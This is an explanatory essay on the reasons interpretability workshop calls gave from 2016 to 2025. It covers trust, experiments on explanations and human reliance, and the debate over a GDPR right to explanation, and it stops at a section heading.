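# Why Study Interpretability? The Reasons Given in Workshop Calls for Papers, 2016 to 2025

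## Interpretability workshops and the texts that announce them

Interpretability is research on making the workings or outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. In a large neural network, that behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why an input leads to a particular output. Since 2016, researchers who want to change this have met at workshops attached to the three main machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

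Workshop organisers usually have to explain to a conference why their subject deserves a room for a day, whereas researchers writing a paper can take the value of their field for granted. The organisers' explanations, each a few paragraphs long, are a fairly regular record of why people thought interpretability was worth doing.

### How a workshop comes about

Workshops are for work in progress and argument, while the main conference is for finished, refereed papers. In its 2016 call for proposals, NIPS described a workshop as an "informal forum" with seven hours of sessions, and encouraged controversial issues and open problems as subjects. Most of the rooms held up to 300 people. In those years NIPS also ran symposia, afternoon and evening meetings on a broader, established theme in halls for 1,300 or more. For 2017 NIPS particularly wanted symposia on the impact of machine learning in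 society, and one symposium that year was on interpretable machine learning.

Researchers propose the subjects, and workshop chairs choose among the proposals. In 2016 ICML asked proposers for "Motivation, impact, and expected outcomes", which it explained as "why this workshop?". By 2024 ICML had ten criteria, including potential impact and "clarity of purpose", and proposers had two pages to explain, among other things, the workshop's appeal to ICML audiences. NeurIPS was more demanding. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou told proposers to list the problems they hoped to see solved and explain why those problems are important and how the workshop would contribute. A successful series earns no credit under these rules, so even the organisers of a fifth edition have to argue for their subject again. The chairs listed relying on past popularity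 as a common pitfall.

Most workshop proposals are rejected. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues) reports 204 proposals and 56 acceptances. The chairs recruited 189 reviewers, who gave almost every proposal at least two reviews. The chairs then balanced the programme across research areas and between theory and applications. They received more strong proposals on large language models (programs that learn to predict text, and the basis of today's chatbots) than they could accept.

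ICLR is a special case because the conference itself asked for workshops on interpretability. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) notes that before 2019 ICLR had a single track for workshop papers and no workshops on particular topics. When the chairs introduced such workshops, their *Call For Workshop Proposals* gave examples of new topics they would welcome, starting with "Interpretable machine learning, fairness in machine learning, transparency, governance and inclusion". Proposers still had to state "Why this topic is important for the ICLR community".

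This is decent evidence that interpretability had become a respectable subject by the autumn of 2018, though the chairs may not have been neutral. The copy of ICLR's *Call for Workshop Proposals* sent to a mailing list is signed "Been and Graham", and "Been" is presumably Been Kim, who had been organising interpretability workshops since 2016. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-organised interpretability meetings at NIPS in 2016 and 2017, was one of three ICML workshop chairs in 2024, the year of the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Some organisers were therefore writing for chairs who already knew the subject well, though none of this shows favouritism.

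Once a workshop is accepted, its organisers issue a call for papers, which invites submissions and lists the topics they want. The timetable is tight. For NeurIPS 2025, proposals were due on 30 May and the chairs' decisions on 4 July. On 13 July the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) emailed its subscribers that the call was open, with papers due on 22 August for a meeting in December.

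With so little time, organisers reuse what they have, and the abstract on the conference website often keeps wording from the proposal they sent to the chairs. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's abstract for ICML 2026, begins with "We propose a third Workshop". *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, an ICLR 2019 abstract by Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues, ends with a paragraph headed "Target Audience", in which the organisers say they expect parts of their programme to generate "a lot of excitement and debate".

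### What counts as interpretability

At a NIPS workshop in 2016, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez said that the demand for "interpretability" was as vague as a demand for "good predictions". Her abstract in the workshop book (NIPS, 2016) proposed dividing interpretability into distinct, concrete objectives, each with its own measure of success. The term remained somewhat vague, and early organisers also used "explainability" for much the same thing, but three kinds of work recur in the calls.

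Some researchers build models that people can read directly. In an ICML tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) showed a rule from a project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Under the rule, patients with asthma have a lower risk. Anyone can read the rule, and a doctor can see what is wrong with it. Doctors regarded asthmatic patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, so those patients did better in the data. A hospital that used the rule to decide who needs less care would withdraw the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

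Other models are too complicated to read, so researchers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a trained model's output without changing the model. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". A second program covers one small patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the network's score for "dog" falls. A heat map then marks the patches that lowered the score most when covered. It shows which parts of the picture mattered to the answer, but not how the network used them.

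Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to fill that gap by reverse engineering a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values the network computes for a particular input) into algorithms that people can understand. For example, if "Harry Potter" has occurred once in a text and "Harry" comes up again, a language model tends to predict "Potter". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced this tendency to pairs of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One head tags each word with the word before it. At the second "Harry", a later head finds the word tagged "Harry", which is "Potter", and makes it a more likely continuation. Researchers can test such an explanation by switching the heads off and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

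The boundaries are loose. Mechanistic research is usually post hoc too, in that it starts from a finished model, but it aims to explain the computation itself. The 2025 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, lists heat-map methods ("saliency, attribution") and mechanistic interpretability as separate topics. By then the mechanistic branch had its own agenda-setting paper, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), with more than twenty authors from AI companies, universities and independent research groups.

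### The main workshops, 2016 to 2025

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) series began at ICML in New York in 2016. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists the economist Susan Athey among the invited speakers, along with computer scientists. The mechanistic interpretability workshop series began at ICML in Vienna in 2024. Three of the workshops held in between (Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Safe Machine Learning, and Debugging Machine Learning Models) had broader subjects than interpretability.

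| Date | Meeting | Conference | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) | ICML, New York | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney |
| 9 December 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS, Barcelona | Wilson, Kim, Herlands |
| 9 December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, Barcelona | Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Steinhardt, Liang |
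| 10 August 2017 | WHI | ICML, Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Weller |
| 7 December 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium) | NIPS, Long Beach | Wilson, Yosinski, Simard, Caruana, Herlands |
| 8 December 2017 | Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments | NIPS, Long Beach | Tosi, Vellido, Álvarez |
| 14 July 2018 | WHI | ICML, Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller |
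| 6 May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning | ICLR, New Orleans | Krakovna and others |
| 6 May 2019 | Debugging Machine Learning Models | ICLR, New Orleans | Adebayo, Lakkaraju, Tan, Caruana, Steinhardt, Sculley |
| 17 July 2020 | WHI | ICML, online | Weller, Xiang, Dhurandhar, Kim, Wei, Varshney, Bhatt |
| 27 July 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML, Vienna | Barez, Geva, Chan, Geiger, Yin, Nanda, Tegmark |
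| December 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability | NeurIPS | Nanda and others |

The organisers of the early workshops came from a small group. Kim helped to organise five of them, and Weller, Wilson, Varshney, Caruana and Steinhardt each helped with more than one. None of the WHI organisers was on the 2024 committee, so a change in the stated reasons between 2020 and 2024 could come from new organisers as easily as from earlier ones changing their minds.

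### Several texts for one meeting

Organisers describe the same workshop in several places, at different lengths and for different readers. For the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, the abstract on the conference website is two sentences long. It defines the field and refers readers to the workshop's own site, but gives no reason for the research. On the workshop site, the organisers begin with reasons, then present a call for papers with six groups of topics and list eleven further subjects for discussion. Someone who read only the abstract would wrongly conclude that the organisers had nothing to say about why the work matters.

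A third text, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, was posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neel Nanda probably wrote it, judging by the six co-organisers it thanks. It presents the workshop as a welcome sign that the field is "gaining legitimacy" in academia and as a chance for field building. These are reasons to hold a workshop rather than to study interpretability, but organisers often don't separate the two.

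Some organisers also write a report afterwards. Krakovna published hers six weeks after ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop. She recalled that one main goal had been to bring together researchers working on near-term safety (the problems of present systems) and long-term safety (the problems they expected from much more advanced ones). A goal recalled later could be hindsight, but the organisers had listed the same aim under "Expected outcomes" in the workshop's abstract.

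### Telling a reason from a topic

A stated motivation is a reason organisers explicitly give for doing interpretability research, while a topic is a subject on which they would accept a paper. Organisers tend to make topic lists long to attract more submissions, so a topic's inclusion is weak evidence that they cared about it. A workable test for a stated motivation is whether a reader could complete the sentence "interpretability matters because..." from the text alone.

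The 2017 NIPS symposium, with proceedings published as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), shows why the test is needed. The call for papers lists "Safe AI and AI Ethics" alongside symbolic regression, as a topic rather than a reason to study interpretability. In the abstract on the NIPS site, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organisers wrote that interpreting models has "profound implications" for safe AI and eight other areas. This barely passes, because they didn't say what the implications are. Further down, they argued that making self-driving cars safe requires "methods of understanding their rare but costly mistakes". This passes easily, because they named a harm and said what interpretability would do about it. Judging how openly a text discusses catastrophe requires a finer scale than this yes-or-no test.

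The same word can be a topic in one call and a motivation in another. Debugging is one of ten topics in the abstract of ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* for 2017. Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues made debugging the purpose of their whole meeting and treated interpretable models as one of four routes to it. Topics phrased as questions are harder to classify. The Safe Machine Learning organisers asked, under "Interpretability", how one can determine that a system works as intended before large-scale deployment, even without a formal specification of what it should do. This entry is in a topic list, but it describes what interpretability would be for, so it is fair to count it as a motivation.

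### What has survived

Conferences keep their own short abstracts online for years. The fuller texts are more easily lost because the organisers host them. ICML's 2016 rules made each workshop responsible for its own website, and many organisers used free services. Some of those sites have disappeared. Several calls survive only as copies on mailing lists or blogs, and copying can introduce errors. The mailing-list version of the ICLR 2019 call has a proposal deadline of 28 October 2019, more than five months after the conference, while ICLR's own page has 2018. Official texts also go out of date. ICML's 2016 call scheduled the workshops for 25 and 26 June, but WHI took place on 23 June.

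A reason stated in a short abstract is good evidence that the organisers gave it, but a reason missing from the abstract may well have been in the full call. The 2020 conference-site abstract by Weller, Xiang and colleagues, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, omits the special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" advertised in the mailing-list announcement, ICML's *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez cited European data protection law on their own site but left it out of their 2017 abstract, *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. The longest surviving text from a given year therefore limits how confidently we can claim that a reason was absent that year.

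The record also favours accepted workshops, because a rejected workshop never issues a call for papers. NeurIPS turned down 148 proposals in 2024 alone. If organisers in 2016 or 2017 argued for interpretability on grounds that the chairs found too speculative or too dull, their arguments probably left no public trace.

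## Trust: decision makers need to understand a model before relying on it

WHI, the ICML workshop on human interpretability, set out the argument from trust most fully in its 2017 abstract on the ICML website. The abstract describes people whose decisions can have "profound consequences", such as doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding prison sentences, and executives deciding whether to buy other companies. Models that learn from historical data increasingly supported these decisions, and the latest trend was to use deep neural networks and other complex systems. These systems often predicted very well, but the organisers wrote that the systems' "black-box nature offers little comfort to decision makers". They concluded that researchers must develop models that are both interpretable and highly accurate if predictions are to be "adopted, trusted, and safely used by decision makers".

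Adoption, trust and safe use are different outcomes. A hospital adopts a model when it starts using it, and a doctor trusts the model when she acts on its predictions. She uses it safely only if she also notices when it is wrong. Comfort might well lead to adoption and trust without safe use, and a doctor who is comfortable with a bad model is more dangerous than one who ignores it. The organisers didn't separate the three outcomes. They ended by saying that this is how machine learning can have an impact on "consequential real-world applications", which suggests that adoption was a large part of what they wanted.

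"Safely" has a narrow meaning here. The harm would be a bad treatment or an unjust sentence, chosen by a decision maker who relied on a wrong prediction. The abstract suggests no other way a model could be dangerous, so it would be wrong to read the word as an early reference to catastrophic risk.

### The other WHI editions

In ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), the organisers of the first WHI called it "a very exciting time" to study interpretable machine learning, because the advances in optimisation and statistics that had made black boxes possible could now help build interpretable models too. This explains why the research had become feasible, but not why it was worth doing. But the listing is only a paragraph long, and the organisers may well have had the trust argument in mind already. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a paper for that workshop, cites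 the doctoral thesis of Been Kim, one of the organisers, as an example of work that treats interpretability as a way to build trust.

In 2018 the workshop included a mathematical defence of interpretability by another organiser, Kush Varshney, and his colleagues. *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) argued that when a human makes the final decision, we should measure how accurate the human and the model are together, rather than how accurate the model is on its own.

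Neither the conference abstract nor the full call for the ICML (2020) workshop includes the earlier paragraph on trust, which mentioned doctors, judges and executives. In the abstract, Weller and colleagues kept the "very exciting time" wording almost unchanged and added that interpretability is a "key bridge" to research on machine reasoning and planning. In the full call, as part of that year's focus on practice, the organisers asked for work on the requirements of "specific stakeholders", such as lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. Their invited speakers included an official from the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

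The organisers probably still believed in trust as a reason, but they seem to have decided that it was too general. In the same month, three of them, Bhatt, Weller and Xiang, published *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) with McKane Andrus, about a meeting where interdisciplinary groups tried to agree on a definition of explainability. One participant's definition was that it is "for a particular stakeholder in a specific context with a chosen goal". On that view, a judge, an executive, and a policymaker who checks how others use a model may each need different things from it.

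### Explanation as something users need

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) held its own workshops on explainable AI (XAI), including one in Stockholm in 2018 that was coordinated with WHI. In the call for papers, *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, Magazzeni and three co-organisers (2018) wrote that users in areas such as medicine and finance "require understanding before committing to decisions with inherent risk". They gave two examples. A delivery drone could tell its remote operator when it will depart from its normal behaviour, for instance to avoid leaving a fragile package somewhere unsafe, which would help the operator manage several drones. A medical system could explain why it recommends aggressive surgery, so that the doctor can provide better care.

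The IJCAI organisers defined the purpose of explanation as improving "the user's performance on a related task". This is a more demanding standard than comfort, and researchers can test it by checking whether the operator manages the drones better with explanations.

Seven years later, the IJCAI (2025) call for papers said that the need for explainability grows as AI systems enter critical applications. It left out the drone, the surgery and the claim about what users require, but kept most of the 2018 questions, including how interfaces should communicate decisions and how to assess the quality of an explanation. The organisers may have simply reused the text, but they apparently thought these questions were open.

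The call for XAI in Action, a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, said researchers had developed so many explanation methods that "their specific applications have become somewhat unclear". The workshop aimed to examine uses in healthcare, law, auditing and other fields, as well as the methods' "inherent limitations". The 2017 WHI call had assumed that doctors and judges need interpretable models, whereas XAI in Action treated the usefulness of explanations as something to find out field by field.

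### Lipton's objection

Zachary Lipton had raised much the same problem at the first WHI. Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant or what it was for. He found five aims in the literature:

- trust in the model
- clues about causes, which scientists could then test by experiment
- transfer to conditions that differ from the training data
- useful information for a human decision maker
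- fair and ethical decisions

A method can serve one of these aims without serving the others. For example, a program that shows a doctor similar past cases may help her reach a diagnosis, even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

Lipton then considered several meanings of "trust". If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, but understanding the model may produce that feeling without improving anyone's decisions.

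Two other senses of trust better support the 2017 organisers' case for interpretability. Trust might mean confidence that a model will do well at what people care about, when this differs from what it was trained to do. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime rates accurately, but not to correct for racial bias in the data or for the effects of sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods. Trust might also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing over to a model that fails only where they fail too, but someone should keep watching if it fails on cases that people find easy. Accuracy scores don't settle either question, so interpretability might help.

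Lipton also thought that pursuing trust could do harm. If developers tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy users, the explanations may be plausible but misleading. He compared this with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Transparent models might win over doctors in the short term but set back health care if they predict less well. He warned against giving up accuracy as "a concession to institutional biases against new methods".

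In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, written for the NIPS symposium on interpretability, Lipton (2017) questioned the claim that doctors refuse to use black boxes. The paper begins with an invented speech by a researcher whose doctors reject a neural network's cancer diagnosis because they want to know the reasons for it. Lipton wrote that few of the people who make this claim had asked doctors what they want. He added that some demands may be impossible to meet. If people want a lender's software to understand what a loan is, no explanation of a model that merely associates applicants with outcomes will satisfy them. He also objected to sceptics who say that human decisions are unexplainable too, because none of them lives as though this were true.

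*What is Interpretable?* (2018), a survey published the following year, supports his complaint. In it, doctors rated linear approximations, simple models that imitate a neural network, as the least useful evidence about the network. Computer scientists had expected these approximations to raise doctors' confidence much more. The finding is relevant to many explanation methods of the time, which produced such approximations, though the researchers cautioned that it needed checking on more data.

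The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules obtained from human specialists, set a discouraging precedent. In slides from May 2016, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2016) recalled that vendors found the market demanded an "Explanation Facility", but "no one ever used these in practice". If he is right, explanations can help sell a system even when nobody uses them.

### Experiments on explanation and reliance

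Explanations make a model safer to use only if they lead people to follow it more when it is right or less when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Participants saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw it either with its internal numbers displayed or as a black box. These combinations made four groups of about 250 people, and a fifth group had no model. All four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between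 them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predictions for these two were far too high.

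People who saw the two-feature model with its numbers guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see inside the model corrected its inflated prediction less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). For the two-bathroom apartment, participants with a model made worse estimates than those without one, and seeing inside the model made the estimates worse still.

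Participants given the simple, visible model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those given the eight-feature black box, but they didn't rely on their model more than the others did. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same main results, but the difference in reported confidence disappeared.

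The remaining experiments suggest a cause. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before learning there would be a model, and those who then saw its numbers corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of the visible model nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the model's details had probably overloaded people, who then failed to notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom.

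This was an early result with a very simple model. Later research gives more support to the claim that explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This is decent evidence for the part of the WHI argument about adoption. It is little evidence for the part about safe use, because the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust. Atf and Lewis also say that trustworthiness should be the aim.

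Most researchers have measured trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, which it defines as "perceived confidence in a system's competence". Only two measured reliance, meaning whether users were willing to hand the task over to the machine. The review lists 23 that measured how well people performed with the system's help, but only five that measured both trust and performance. So in medicine, the example that advocates of the trust argument use most, few experimenters have looked at whether people who trust a system more also do better with it.

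Researchers who do measure behaviour have found mixed effects. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment in which users could explore explanations through a chat assistant. It measured appropriate reliance in two ways: how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one, and how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Greater trust made participants more likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, so they did better on the first measure and worse on the second, and the two effects cancelled out.

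A more favourable result comes from an experiment on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. For a rejected loan, a point explanation might give one income at which the bank would have approved it, and an interval explanation would give a range of incomes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that only interval explanations made people rely on the model significantly more than a control group did. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features. The effect of explanations on reliance evidently depends heavily on their form and context, so "explanations increase reliance" is too broad a claim even where the result is positive.

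*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls it a false assumption that explanations can calibrate trust, or match it to a system's actual reliability. The paper cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever the explanation said. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a neuroradiology study with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, detailed and fluent reasons led people to defer to the model even when its recommendations were wrong. If explanations work like this, the mere presence of an explanation facility may have given Dietterich's customers in the 1980s what they wanted from it.

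### What a defender can reply

The participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople paid $2.50 or less, whereas the WHI organisers were thinking of doctors and judges, who know their subject and answer for their mistakes. This difference is a fair objection to those experiments, but the neuroradiology result suggests that the same problem can occur in medical settings.

Another reply is that the system around the explanation is badly designed. People caught more mistakes when they had to give their own answer first, and *Beyond Explainable AI* recommends similar measures, such as making users say why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. But these remedies may not need interpretability. A hospital could ask doctors for their own diagnosis first, or flag unusual patients, even if its model were a complete black box.

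Some defenders of interpretability would give up only post-hoc explanation. In the abstract of a talk for the conference series MLconf, Cynthia Rudin, an invited speaker at WHI in 2018, called explanations of black boxes unreliable and potentially misleading. She argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can read, which don't seem to be less accurate and are easier to fix. Her proposal answers Lipton's worry about misleading explanations and, if she is right about accuracy, his worry about losing it. But people could read the apartment model, and reading it made them worse at catching its mistakes.

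The proof by Varshney and colleagues is an attempt to show that interpretability must help in principle. They imagined a machine and a human who each have separate evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is ill. The machine sends a message, and the human combines it with her own evidence and decides. A black box can send only two messages, "ill" or "healthy". An interpretable model can send three or more. Let $p_j$ be the probability of message $j$ when the patient is ill and $q_j$ its probability when the patient is healthy. The value of the messages is their Chernoff information:

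$$C = -\log \min_{0<\lambda<1} \sum_{j} p_j^{1-\lambda} q_j^{\lambda}$$

If ill and healthy patients produce each message equally often, the sum is 1 and $C$ is zero, so the messages don't help tell the two groups apart. The more the groups' messages differ, the smaller the sum and the larger $C$. With a larger $C$, the best possible decision maker's error rate falls faster as evidence accumulates.

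Suppose a model sends "high", "borderline" and "low" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for ill patients, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for healthy ones. The smallest value of the sum is about 0.79. A black box that reports both "high" and "borderline" as "ill" raises it to about 0.84, so information is lost. The doctor can no longer tell that a case is borderline and that she should go by her own evidence. (The published proof adds the machine's Chernoff information to the human's, which is valid only if the same $\lambda$ minimises both sums. The conclusion survives, because finer messages lower the machine's sum at every $\lambda$.)

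The theorem is a good reason to judge the human and the machine as a team, but it is a weak defence of interpretability. As Varshney and colleagues acknowledge, a black box that reports a rough confidence score also counts as interpretable in their model, though nobody understands it any better. They also assumed that the human combines evidence perfectly and isn't overwhelmed by a few extra messages. But the people looking at apartments had more information than the black-box groups and made worse use of it.

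A better reply is that someone else can understand the model on the decision maker's behalf. In the pneumonia case, one doctor who reads the rule about asthma before a hospital adopts the model can protect every patient it would have harmed, and the doctors who later use the corrected model don't have to read it. They can trust it because someone competent has checked it, much as they trust a drug that a regulator has approved. None of the experiments above counts against this. But on this view, trust is a by-product of finding and fixing faults, and the person who most needs to understand the model is its inspector, whom the 2017 organisers didn't mention.

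## Law: the GDPR and the claimed right to explanation

While the argument from trust concerns people who use a model, the argument from law concerns people the model affects, such as an applicant whom a bank's software turns down. In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with personal data. If the GDPR entitles that applicant to an explanation, a bank that can't explain its model is breaking the law, so someone has to work on interpretability even if doctors and judges don't ask for it.

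### Goodman and Flaxman's claim

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman brought this argument to machine learning researchers in a paper for the first WHI, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). They wrote in the abstract that the law "will also effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. When they published a version in *AI Magazine* the following year, they changed "will" to "may" and limited the right to decisions that significantly affect the user.

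Goodman and Flaxman also changed the legal basis. The workshop version relied on a recital, as the legal scholars Selbst and Powles (2017) pointed out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, and they help courts interpret the law but don't impose duties of their own. The *AI Magazine* version relied instead on Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These articles are a better basis, but the paper spends only a few sentences on them.

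They wrote that an explanation should, at a minimum, show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Someone could then find out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for an applicant from a minority, or which features matter most. They thought linear models were easy to explain in this way and neural networks were perhaps the hardest.

Goodman and Flaxman also used three barriers to transparency that Burrell had identified earlier. Companies hide how they make decisions, most people can't read code, and the mathematics of machine learning doesn't match the way people reason. They wrote that the GDPR partly addresses secrecy and tries to help people without technical training by requiring plain language. They saw the mismatch as more a matter for the people who choose and design algorithms. They called the difficulties "good problems to have" and encouraged computer scientists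 to take the lead.

Citing the GDPR probably appealed to workshop organisers because it could give employers a financial reason to pay for interpretability research. Fines under the law can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and it covers companies anywhere that process the data of EU residents.

### Three calls that argued from law

Tosi and colleagues used the claim in their call for the NIPS 2017 workshop on safety-critical environments. They wrote that the GDPR has an article on automated decisions that "in fact, establishes a policy" on people's right to an explanation, and warned that this "could jeopardize" the use of any method that people can't interpret, at least in applications that affect individuals. They concluded that the law put interpretability "at the forefront" for the machine learning community. They clearly presented the law as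 a motivation, and also listed the right to an explanation among their topics.

The claim in the call almost certainly came from Goodman and Flaxman. Both texts contain the phrase "the right of citizens to receive an explanation for algorithmic decisions", and both give April 2018 as the date the law would take effect. But Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the law would "effectively" create a right, or that it might create one, while the call used "in fact" instead.

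The GDPR can't have been the original motive for at least one of the NIPS workshop's organisers, Alfredo Vellido. He and two colleagues published a paper on interpretable models in 2012, years before the EU adopted the law, and Goodman and Flaxman cited it among the research already making algorithms easier to inspect. Vellido probably saw the law as a new argument for research he already thought worthwhile.

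Tosi and colleagues may have left the GDPR out of their abstract on the NIPS website to save space, since they kept the sentences on either side of the legal passage.

Vellido and Tosi made a stronger claim the following year, when they and two others organised a special session at IWBBIO, a conference on bioinformatics and biomedical engineering. Their call, *Interpretable Models in Biomedicine and Bioinformatics*, gave two reasons for the growing interest in interpretability. One was the success of deep learning, whose models hospitals might refuse to adopt because nobody could explain them. The other was the GDPR, which the organisers wrote "mandates a right to explanation" covering "all decisions made by automated or artificially intelligent algorithmic systems".

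*Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, uses the same description of the decisions, word for word, in its abstract. They were reporting a claim others had made "widely and repeatedly", and two sentences later they gave their reasons for doubting it. So the IWBBIO organisers seem to have taken their statement of the law, directly or second-hand, from a paper that disputes it. This was probably carelessness, but it suggests that they hadn't looked closely at whether the right existed.

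A third call, *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was more careful. It was for a joint workshop at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. The organisers wrote that opaque systems raise "legal, ethical and practical concerns" and that the GDPR "suggests in one of its clauses" that people should be able to obtain explanations of automated decisions and challenge them. They also cited a statement on algorithmic transparency from the ACM, a society for computer scientists, and a set of European recommendations. They treated the law as one sign among several that people wanted more scrutiny of automated decisions. That argument works even if the GDPR creates no right to explanation, so it was much safer than the argument in the 2018 call.

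Goodman and Flaxman first presented their argument at WHI, but there is little sign that the workshop's organisers took it up themselves. In their 2017 abstract, the organisers justify interpretability by the need for trust, and their 2020 call mentions lawyers as one of several groups of stakeholders. The full calls for the early editions may still have cited the GDPR.

The organisers who cited the law worked mainly in Europe. Tosi was at a company in Oxford and Vellido at a university in Barcelona, and EU research grants helped pay for the 2019 workshop. European researchers had probably heard more about the law, although American companies were subject to the same fines.

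### Testing the 2018 sentence

The IWBBIO organisers made four claims in two sentences: that the GDPR is a directive, that enforcement began in April 2018, that the law covers all automated decisions, and that it mandates a right to explanation. These are the relevant parts of the GDPR:

| Provision | Content | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations must tell people about automated decision-making, its likely consequences for them and "the logic involved" | Yes |
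| Article 15 | People can obtain the same information on request | Yes |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest it | Yes |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards for such decisions "should" include an explanation of the decision reached | No |

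The GDPR is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, not a directive, which sets goals that each state turns into national law. Goodman and Flaxman had explained the difference in *AI Magazine*. The date is also wrong, because the GDPR applied from May 2018. The EU adopted it in April 2016, which may explain the mistake.

The claim about "all decisions" is a more serious error. Article 22 covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, while a music app's choice of the next song would presumably not count.

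This limit matters particularly in medicine. The IWBBIO organisers were concerned with decision *support* systems, which advise a doctor who then makes the decision. If the doctor actually weighs the advice, the decision isn't solely automated. Having a doctor sign whatever the computer recommends may not be enough to avoid Article 22. Draft guidelines from the European data protection authorities, quoted by Selbst and Powles, require someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". But doctors ordinarily have both, so the legal argument was weakest in the field where these organisers used it.

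Whether the GDPR mandates a right to explanation at all was a harder question, and in 2018 legal scholars were still arguing about it.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

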